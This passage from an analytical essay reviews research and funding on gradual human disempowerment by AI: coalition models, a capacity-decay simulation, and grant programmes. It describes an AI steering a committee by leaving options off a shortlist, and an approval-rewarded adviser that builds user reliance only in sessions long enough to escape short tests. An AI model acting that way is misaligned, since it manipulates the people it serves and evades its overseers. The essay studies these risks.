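| AI writes the shortlist | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |

After two AI systems are admitted, 30 of the 35 minimal coalitions include at least one of them. The bottom row is identical to the top row, although the people in the bottom row may have lost all control.

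Suppose the site could hold a clinic, housing, a data centre or a car park. Three of the five committee members rank the options in that order, and the other two differ only in preferring housing to the clinic. If the committee sees all four options, the clinic wins, beating housing by three votes to two and the others by five to none. If the system shortlists only the data centre and the car park, the committee unanimously chooses the data centre. No member was outvoted or pressured, yet all five would have preferred either of the options the system left out.

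An auditor could detect this by counting the coalitions that could get each project the town might have built. Even five people together cannot get the clinic unless the system lists it, so every coalition that can get the clinic now includes the system. But the auditor would need to know what the system had left out. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview RAND published in June 2026, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people do not know about options that have disappeared.

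The example also counts against one of the recommendations. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. A minimum number of human votes would protect the town against the first two changes. The committee with the AI shortlist would easily meet that minimum, unless the rule also covered whoever chooses the options.

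In the model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. This describes a dictatorship, but also a committee that decides only by unanimous agreement, since its one minimal coalition is its whole membership. An auditor could not tell the two apart by counting coalitions, and would also have to look at who is in the last one.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to recover from that state: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive. Counting coalitions doesn't prove any of these claims. The report recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital or tax office could do that with a drill.

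The model provides a list of things to count. In June RAND was still developing "agency audits" that would apply the approach to new AI models. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system handles. These are all easier to observe than a missing option, but a committee like the one above could score well on all of them.

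### Dates for a point of no return

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, goes furthest, putting dates on the loss of human control over government. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises at the expense of slower and less visible dangers. In this March 2026 paper, AI systems that compete for attention push whatever is most alarming. Governments spend their money and staff on emergencies, experts in prevention leave, and officials hand more decisions to AI because they are less and less able to make them well. The central equation is

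$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here *C* is an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and *D* is the share of decisions it has delegated. *U* is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from delegation, at 0.08, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 6 per cent of the original after 15 years and 2 per cent after 20.

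In the simulation, the point of no return arrives after 15 to 20 years. It arrives after 40 to 50 years with the lowest values of δ and α that Sahoo tries, and after 8 to 12 years with the highest. The timing therefore depends heavily on these two values, and the evidence for them is poor.

For the effect of disuse, Sahoo relies partly on *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a study that supposedly shows complex skills fading by 10 to 20 per cent a month without practice. Another source, cited for what institutions lose when people in key roles change, is listed in the references as an article about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also converts monthly losses of roughly 10 to 20 per cent inconsistently, into 8 to 12 per cent a year in one place and 60 to 95 per cent in another. The second range is about right, since losing 10 per cent a month compounds to 72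 per cent over a year.

Even sound figures on individual skills would not have shown how quickly a government loses its skills, because a ministry whose staff are out of practice can hire someone, run a training course or keep a good manual. Sahoo's figures from government outsourcing, also 8 to 12 per cent a year, are a more sensible comparison, because a government that passes work to contractors may lose the people who could have checked it. However, one of the two sources for those figures is a magazine article.

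Better numbers would not strengthen the main conclusion, that a point of no return exists on every setting, because the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity. Capacity can only stay level or fall, so if an institution keeps delegating a fixed share of its work, its capacity must eventually drop below any threshold above zero. The three settings change only how soon this happens, yet Sahoo treats getting the same result under all three as a sign that it is robust. One chart shows capacity recovering under a full package of reforms, which the equation as printed could not produce.

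Sahoo also compares the theory with American budgets. Spending classed as prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from about 86 to about 52 per cent of all federal spending, but the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year, so the percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. AI did not allocate this money, so even the corrected figures could show at most that crises crowd out prevention.

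The paper's most useful part is its list of five possible indicators. One compares how long policy experts stay in prevention jobs with how long they stay in agencies that react to crises, which a personnel office could probably work out from existing records. Another counts how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations. Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are very uncertain and that data from one country's budget is not enough, and would like at least thirty years of data from ten or more organisations. Such a study could find that capacity recovers, a result the simulation could not produce.

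### An adviser that benefits from reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026) has much sounder mathematics. It is about a person who repeatedly consults an AI, and it addresses an old idea in AI safety, that a system which can only answer questions is safe because people are free to ignore it. People can ignore any one answer, but their habits change. In the paper's example, a driver who finds an assistant's directions reliable stops checking them, and a year later could not work out the route alone.

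The model tracks reliance, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

In this equation, δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. If δ is 0 and η is 0.01, someone who follows the advice 20 per cent of the time will follow it 20.8 per cent of the time in the next round.

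The paper's index of disempowerment, the gap between what the person could have achieved alone and what they can now expect, has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = L_{\mathrm{disp}}(t) + L_{\mathrm{chan}}(t) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Ben}_t]$$

The first term of the index is the damage that past advice has already done to the person's circumstances, for instance by persuading them to leave a good job. The second is how much they can no longer guarantee for themselves because they now rely on the adviser. The third, which is subtracted, is how much better the adviser treats them than the worst possible one would. Suppose someone could have scored 10 alone at the start. Earlier advice has left them in a position worth 9, and because of their reliance they could be sure of only 5 if the adviser turned against them. The adviser is fairly decent, and they can expect 7. The index is 1 + 4 − 2, or 3.

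The main result concerns an adviser rewarded for the user's approval. Each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant. In the paper's numerical example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and raises reliance by up to 0.01. The added reliance raises approval by up to 0.01 in every later round, because people who rely on an adviser question it less. The adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before.

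In a relationship of 15 rounds, one such message at the very start brings later gains of about 0.097, slightly less than the adviser loses by sending it. With 16 rounds, the gains are about 0.102, which is more than the loss. The ideal adviser therefore builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15, so a tester who tried only short sessions would see nothing wrong. If the relationship has no end and reliance never fades, the ideal adviser with the same numbers builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice nearly half the time, and then goes back to being as helpful as possible.

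Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, and a fixed cap on reliance limits the second part of the index. Neither safeguard repairs circumstances that earlier advice has damaged, which is a reason to install both from the start.

The result depends on the premise that reliance raises approval. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* give this some support, although they concern a broader set of behaviours. The experiment with the preference model supports it less. The paper also doesn't account for skills fading when unused, or for people using advice to form better plans of their own.

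The paper describes its guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic." A limit on reliance works only if someone outside the conversation sets it and nothing said in the conversation can change it. In a whole society, the officials who set the limit would also be consulting AI. The paper leaves this larger question to Kulveit and colleagues.

### Adding people up

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to extend the idea of empowerment from one person to a population without asking what anyone wants. They measure how many different goals a person could reach, and how reliably.

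With the setting they recommend, a person who can certainly reach any one of eight goals has three bits of power, and doubling the number of goals adds one bit. If the same person had only a 50% chance of reaching each of the eight goals, they would have one bit. The measure can also account for what people know and how well they reason.

Heitzig and Potham give most weight to the people with the least power when they combine individuals' power into a joint score. In a simple version of their formula, two people with three bits of power each have a joint score of 2. If one has five bits and the other has one, the total is unchanged but the joint score falls to about 0.9. The score would therefore fall in a society where a few owners of AI gained power while everyone else lost it, even if average power did not.

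So a measure of collective power can be defined without agreement about what society wants, but using it requires a model of how the world would respond to each person's actions, and nobody has one for a country. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for AI systems to pursue, not as an official statistic, and have left testing it to a companion paper.

Researchers at MIT studied society-level effects by modeling a community's general knowledge, which lasts only as long as people keep learning things for themselves. AI agents that supply good information give each person less reason to make the effort. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and the amount of shared knowledge the community retains has a tipping point. This is a structural risk in the strict sense, because it arises even when the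 AI works well and each person behaves sensibly. The model covers only knowledge, so someone would have to show separately that a community that knows less also has less influence over its government.

### The index and the model from 1930

Two of the projects that Duvenaud described in August 2025, the Gradual Disempowerment Index and forecasting tests on historical language models, might produce evidence about whole societies. The summary of Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud describes the research as being at a "beta" stage.

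More than a year later, no version of the index appears to be public, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* is still the nearest thing to one.

The historical models are further along. Levine and colleagues trained talkie on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from texts dated no later than 1930. To measure how surprising later events were to the model, they calculated the number of bits per byte needed to encode nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. This number is higher when the model assigns the wording a lower probability.

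The rise in surprise after 1930 is a sensible check that the model lacks later knowledge, but it doesn't show how well the model can forecast. A sentence about a television broadcast may surprise the model because the vocabulary is new, even if the change was predictable. Levine and colleagues call the check an early attempt and are still developing tests of how forecasts improve with larger models and worsen over longer periods.

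They also had trouble keeping later events out of the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released model contains some details of the Second World War, the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove documents containing anachronisms. Someone testing political forecasts from 1930 would want to ask about events like these.

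Another difficulty is turning old printed pages into text. A model trained on text from conventional scanning software learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. In April, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and thought they could eventually gather enough text to match the original ChatGPT.

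In a test closer to gradual disempowerment, researchers could ask such a model about changes after 1930, such as the spread of voting rights or the growth of welfare spending. They could then compare its answers with what happened and with a simple projection of earlier trends. If the model did no better than the projection, there would be little reason to trust the same method on the 2030s.

Of the work described here, only the conversation study collected new data on how people behave, and it stops at the individual.

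| Work | Method | Level studied | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's in Charge?* | AI classification of real conversations | Person | Chatbots can distort people's beliefs, judgments and actions |
| *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* | Mathematical proof | Person | An adviser rewarded for approval can gain by building reliance |
| Moon and Boudreaux | Formal model of group decisions | Organisation | People can lose collective control in three distinct ways |
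| Heitzig and Potham | Mathematical proof | Person, combined into a population | Human power can be measured without knowing people's goals |
| Sahoo | Simulation, with one budget series | Organisation and society | Neglect of prevention leads to an irreversible loss of control |
| MIT | Mathematical model | Society | Very accurate AI can erode shared knowledge |
| Levine and colleagues | Language model trained on old texts | Society | A model can anticipate events after its training data ends |

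## What new money has and has not produced

*Who's in Charge?* and the RAND model of group decisions came largely from people whose employers already paid them to do research. Most academics who might study gradual disempowerment would need a grant first. Since 2024 several foundations, a government institute and an AI company have offered money for work on this or closely related subjects, which is starting to make it possible to check whether funding leads to research.

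### What each explanation predicts

If poor incentives are the obstacle, capable people already know what they would study, and grants should bring studies with data within a year or two. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague is a small example, since it had begun bargaining experiments and cut them back for lack of money. If researchers lack methods, grants will give them time but they still won't know what to measure, so they should produce essays, agendas and frameworks. If no discipline owns the problem, grants should bring respectable studies that nobody can combine, because economists and political scientists will have measured influence differently. If the neglect is reasonable, funders who understand the argument are likely to spend their money on something else.

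A funder can also produce any of these results by accident. Six-month grants encourage essays even where good methods exist, and a funder that likes variety will get scattered work. Researchers who need money may relabel a study they had already planned. So what each funder asked for matters as well as what it got.

### Thirteen grants against concentrated power

The earliest programme came before the paper that made gradual disempowerment prominent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, offered up to $4 million for projects under its programme *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It reviewed proposals in July and October 2024 and funded 13 projects, expecting to give each between $100,000 and $500,000. The programme page doesn't give the total awarded, but if the institute stayed within the $4 million, the average grant was at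 most about $308,000.

Some of the topics the institute suggested were very close to gradual disempowerment. Applicants could study how people might keep their agency "in a world of unvalued labour", or how to align economic, sociocultural and governance forces, which are roughly the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues wrote about a few months later. Applicants could also design AI assistants loyal to individuals. The institute also described a future with no human in charge, but it meant one in which an uncontrolled superintelligence takes over quickly.

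The institute has published summaries of at least nine of the projects, which fall roughly into four types.

| Type of project | Number | What the grantees planned to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tools and tests | 3 | A call for research on safeguards that users cannot strip from open models; a system that lets publishers control and charge for their data; simulated tests of defences against online manipulation |
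| Journalism | 2 | Investigations of AI developers' influence, with data on their lobbying and campaign contributions |
| Law and policy | 2 | A framework for antitrust cases that affect national security; a review of surveillance laws |
| Measurement and forecasting | 2 | An index of how AI helps governments become authoritarian; a model of how likely various kinds of lock-in are |

Most of these grantees promised an output that outsiders could inspect, such as a dataset, a prototype or a benchmark. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers in this area can only write essays. But none of the nine projects is about what happens to people's influence when their labour loses its value, although the institute had invited proposals on that question. Perhaps nobody submitted a good one, or the reviewers preferred others. Finding out would require seeing the rejected applications.

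The grant for the lock-in model went to Formation Research, which was recruiting for work on gradual disempowerment in 2026. Money for lock-in research may therefore have helped sustain an organisation that then took up gradual disempowerment. This is a good way for a small field to grow, but it makes the effect of any one programme hard to trace.

### Targeted work, within months

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) involves larger sums, with typical grants expected to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. One grant at the top of that range would total $3 million, three quarters of everything the Future of Life Institute had offered. Longview also offered to pay individuals to move into the field, for instance by buying academics out of their teaching, which addresses the incentive problem about as directly as a funder can.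 *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a Longview programme officer's post announcing the call, describes the problem as possibly among the world's most important and neglected.

The ninth of the call's twelve priority areas, "Political economy for a changed world", covers labour's falling share of income, mass unemployment, and governments that live on revenue from AI and so no longer need their citizens' taxes. Longview calls this last possibility an intelligence resource curse, which is the rentier-state argument applied to AI. Applicants could propose models, institutional designs, or data collection and analysis. A political scientist who wanted to compare Gulf monarchies that depend on their citizens to different degrees could have applied with very few changes to the proposal.

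The area differs from gradual disempowerment in why it is funded. Longview wants societies to handle these changes well so that they can better resist a small group that tries to take control. If the political scientist found that governments stop listening to citizens they don't need, but that no faction gains from it, the result would be important to Kulveit and colleagues. It would matter to Longview mainly if it made despotism more likely.

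Longview also wanted proposals to be "targeted", meaning that they address a specific way AI could concentrate power, or a defence against it, and not neighbouring subjects such as AI safety in general or existing inequality. This is a sensible way to discourage applicants from relabelling other work. But it can disadvantage research on gradual disempowerment, which is mainly about how losses in the economy, the state and culture feed one another, because a study of all three can easily look unfocused.

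The other demanding condition is speed. Longview prefers projects that produce useful results "in months rather than years", though it will consider longer ones. It thinks steps towards extreme power concentration that would be hard to reverse could come within five years, and on that view a careful study that reports in 2032 would be of little use. But this preference favours simulations and models over the observation of real institutions, where evidence is scarcest. Kulveit's bargaining experiments could probably be finished in time, and another of Longview's areas includes AI delegates that faithfully represent people. A study of forty public offices would probably take too long.

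Longview adds that projects should not merely "marginally advance the literature". Yet results accumulate only if someone does marginal work, such as repeating a promising study elsewhere, and a proposal to do that will sound dull.

The call could still fund work that supplies evidence on gradual disempowerment, even if that work may not mention it. In the area on government, Longview would support efforts to require agencies to keep officials' chat logs and the traces that AI agents leave as records. Outside researchers would need those data to estimate how often a ministry's officials ask a chatbot what to decide. Under "situation monitoring", Longview would pay people to find out how governments really use AI in critical functions.

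### Fourteen policy projects

OpenAI set the clearest requirements for method. Its *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) invited proposals between 12 May and 28 June and asked for "well-defined and answerable questions". Applicants had to name their methods, explain why these suited the question, and describe what they would deliver, usually within 6 to 12 months. They also had to say which proposals in OpenAI's own April policy paper their project would develop, evaluate or challenge, so even critics had to start from the company's ideas.

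More than 400 people and organisations applied. In August, OpenAI chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The cash averages about $71,000 per project. Most of the projects are not closely related to structural risk. They include a prototype system for organising patients' records in Brazilian hospitals, a comparison of how American states supply power to data centres, and a design for sharing information about biological threats across borders.

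Two come closer. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, will analyse how AI could change the balance among labour income, company profits, capital gains and other sources of public revenue. This covers the first half of the rentier-state argument but not the second, which is about how a government treats citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. The foundation will instead judge tax options by neutrality, simplicity, transparency, stability and efficiency.

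Researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul will test whether AI methods, checked by people, can assess how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. They plan to produce a pilot dataset and a codebook covering members' use of evidence, polarisation and the quality of scrutiny. This work comes much closer to measuring an institution's condition than adoption figures do. If the method works, it could be used to compare sessions from before and after members' offices began to rely on chatbots. The planned study doesn't include that comparison, but other researchers could reuse its codebook, which matters because little else in this field can be reused.

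A third project, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, will turn people's financial transactions into anonymised profiles, then use AI agents to simulate how households would respond to a policy before the government introduces it. The researchers will test the simulations against how people responded to earlier policies. Better forecasts may well lead to better policies, but they also give the government slightly less need to consult its citizens, which could contribute to gradual disempowerment.

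Raymond Douglas offered free comments on ten plans and had received seven by April 2026, while OpenAI received hundreds of proposals in under seven weeks. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's topics ranged from tax to mathematics and most applicants could stay within their own field. Still, it suggests that many policy researchers will write a detailed plan on someone else's questions if they might be paid.

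### Public money and a much larger coalition

The best example of scattered work is a set of British government grants. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for "systemic" AI safety, chosen from over 300 applications. The subjects include judicial decisions, hospitals, high-hazard industries, telecom networks and wearable cameras. One team would study how councils and other public bodies adopt AI, and others would study the skills that workers need alongside it. Several would study how AI agents compete and cooperate, including whether they might collude without any designer intending it. This last subject is structural risk in the strict sense, so structural risk had received some funding before 2026.

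This could be because no discipline is responsible for the problem, or because the funder wanted to protect many sectors and chose projects for breadth. One can't tell which from the titles alone. One would have to read the finished studies to see whether, for example, the teams working on courts and councils had measured people's control over decisions in comparable ways. One of the 20 projects may make such comparisons easier, since it aims to develop ways of investigating systemic AI incidents and learning from them.

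The largest sum by far comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the five-year commitment, which covers democracy, work, education, the arts and security. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, describes the first $8 million from the pooled fund and another $10 million to be awarded through an open call. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute for policy research on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center for training journalists. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which will host discussions in public libraries about how communities can have a voice in how AI is built and used.

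Few of these grants fund concrete research. Most pay for advocacy, reporting, education and public discussion, which may do more good than another study would. Someone who shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry might still want to know whether anyone will have to listen to the communities once they speak up. The coalition could afford to study this, since one per cent of its budget is $5 million, more than the Future of Life Institute's entire programme.

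### The closest call so far

The nearest thing to a dedicated call for work on gradual disempowerment is the "Human Empowerment" area of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed on 31 October 2026. Foresight, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, treats where people should keep control as a partly empirical question. It suggests that control is worth keeping where it demonstrably improves results, where it matters for its own sake (because someone must be answerable, for instance), or where people could not get it back after giving it up. Elsewhere, it says, insisting on human control may waste much of the good that AI could do.

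Foresight wants evidence and decision rules that tell these cases apart, and tools for detecting "hollow" oversight, in which people appear to supervise a system but nobody is really in charge. An auditor who planted errors in the work of two benefits agencies would be doing almost exactly this. The institute also invites researchers to measure what society gives up by insisting on control, so it would welcome a finding that human supervisors only make things worse as much as the opposite. Few others who write about the subject are so explicit about wanting to hear either answer.

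Foresight's grants are modest, typically $30,000 to $100,000, with the smaller amounts going to this area and to one on insurance. Longview usually expects to give a single project at most $2 million a year. Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will work in person at its offices or spend dedicated time there, and it looks for milestones within one to three years. A professor of public administration with good contacts in local government and a full teaching load might not be able to accept those terms.

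The area concerns decisions about particular tasks and organisations. It does not obviously cover whether losing economic influence leads to losing political influence, though Foresight says its examples are not exhaustive.

### Training new researchers

Training programmes fund people instead of projects, and the paper's authors have mentored in at least one. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes a ten-week research phase from June to August in which 57 mentors supervised 98 fellows working on AI safety. Four of the paper's authors mentored one fellow, GideonF, so a single summer project involved a large share of the world's experts on the subject.

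The project took up a real gap in the argument, which is how people could permanently lose control even if developers had learned to build AI systems that always shut down when told to. GideonF describes eight routes. The owners of the off switch might give it up because they come to believe that AI systems have rights or fear that a rival will use the switch against them. The law might forbid arbitrary shutdowns. Shutting the systems down might do more harm than anyone would accept, since hospitals and power stations would by then depend on them. Or any company that ever uses its switch might lose business to companies that don't, so companies keep their switches but stop using them.

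All eight routes are plausible enough to be worth testing, but the post reports no test of any of them. This is what we would expect if the missing-methods explanation is right. But ten weeks is very little time, and GideonF shared the post as an interim summary to get comments before finishing a paper.

The comments also raised questions about how to study the problem. One reader objected that nobody had defined the control that people supposedly have now. Even today, most citizens of a democracy could not reliably get a company to switch off a data centre if they wanted to. Krueger replied that he tends to see gradual disempowerment as a continuation of older trends, such as advertising and automated trading, whereas Duvenaud would stress that things change once people become redundant. If Krueger is right, researchers can learn a good deal from the past few decades, but if Duvenaud is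 right, the most important part of the process has no precedent. Another reader proposed a question that simulations could address, namely how many AI agents, with how much variation in their aims, a society can contain before human influence collapses.

MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, a more realistic period for a study with data. According to MATS, its mentors for the programme that ran from late September to 4 December 2026 included Deger Turan, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Turan also works on forecasting and has built tools that connect communities with officials, so his fellows may not have worked on gradual disempowerment.

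### Why an ambitious minister is easier to fund

Longview, the Future of Life Institute and Forethought have each issued calls specifically for work on power concentration. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, open until February 2026, offered money, advice and practical help to people who wanted to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration or of coups carried out with AI, even if they had no concrete idea. Nobody seems to have issued a comparable call for gradual disempowerment alone.

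Part of the reason is that Longview judges grant proposals largely by their theory of change, an account of how the work would lead to its intended outcome. In the imaginary tax service, someone worried about the ambitious minister can write this account in a paragraph. Auditors record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check it against an independent register, so the minister cannot secretly substitute a version that takes personal orders. The software refuses unlawful instructions and reports them to a court. Longview's call includes versions of all these measures, and Forethought lists rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical ways to enforce them, and ways to divide authority among several people.

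None of these measures would change the prudent finance ministry. An applicant could propose to measure whether the ministry still cares about people who pay no tax, but would have to explain what anyone should do with the answer. Longview recognises that clear theories of change are hard to form in this area and says it often backs projects that may fail. Even so, a reviewer with two good proposals will tend to prefer the one that would produce a safeguard.

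There are other reasons for the order of the calls. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals before *Gradual Disempowerment* existed, so it could hardly have used the name. Funders may also think a seizure of power is more likely or more urgent than gradual disempowerment, as Tom Davidson and most participants in the February 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders apparently did. Forethought's staff know the argument about gradual disempowerment very well, and Longview's staff know at least the part about revenue, so their choices are some evidence that informed people find other work more valuable.

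This evidence is weaker than it looks. Longview included the loss of a state's dependence on its citizens, and Foresight made human control one of its areas. Both were willing to put some money into the subject, though less than its advocates would like. A preference for problems with known defences also puts any little-studied problem at a disadvantage.

### What the dates leave open

Most of this money is too recent to have produced anything.

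| Funder | Applications closed | When results could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2024 | Projects may last up to three years |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 2027 |
| Longview Philanthropy | July 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Foresight Institute | October 2026 | Some time after the awards, due around the end of January 2027 |

Longview's call lists no grantees, and a six-month project that began the day after the deadline would still be running in December 2026. The lack of published studies from these calls is therefore not evidence against the view that incentives are the obstacle. A burst of essays in early 2027 would be only weak evidence that methods are the obstacle, because researchers usually finish essays before they finish collecting data. The British grants are older, and their seed projects were to produce findings within twelve months, but their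 subject was resilience in general.

The results, when they arrive, will test the explanations only loosely, because they will reflect what the funders chose to support. If OpenAI's grantees answer well-defined questions, that will be partly because OpenAI rejected every applicant who didn't ask one. Longview wanted to fund defences against coups, so its grantees may produce those. No funder has yet put a few million dollars into gradual disempowerment specifically, for long enough to study real institutions and see the results.

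A funder could learn more by tracking the applicants it rejects. Suppose Foresight received 40 sound proposals on human empowerment and could afford to fund ten. If it chose the ten by lottery, it could check after two years how many people in each group had finished a study with data. If the funded applicants had done so far more often, lack of money probably held the others back. If hardly anyone in either group had, the next grants might be better spent developing a measure they could all use.
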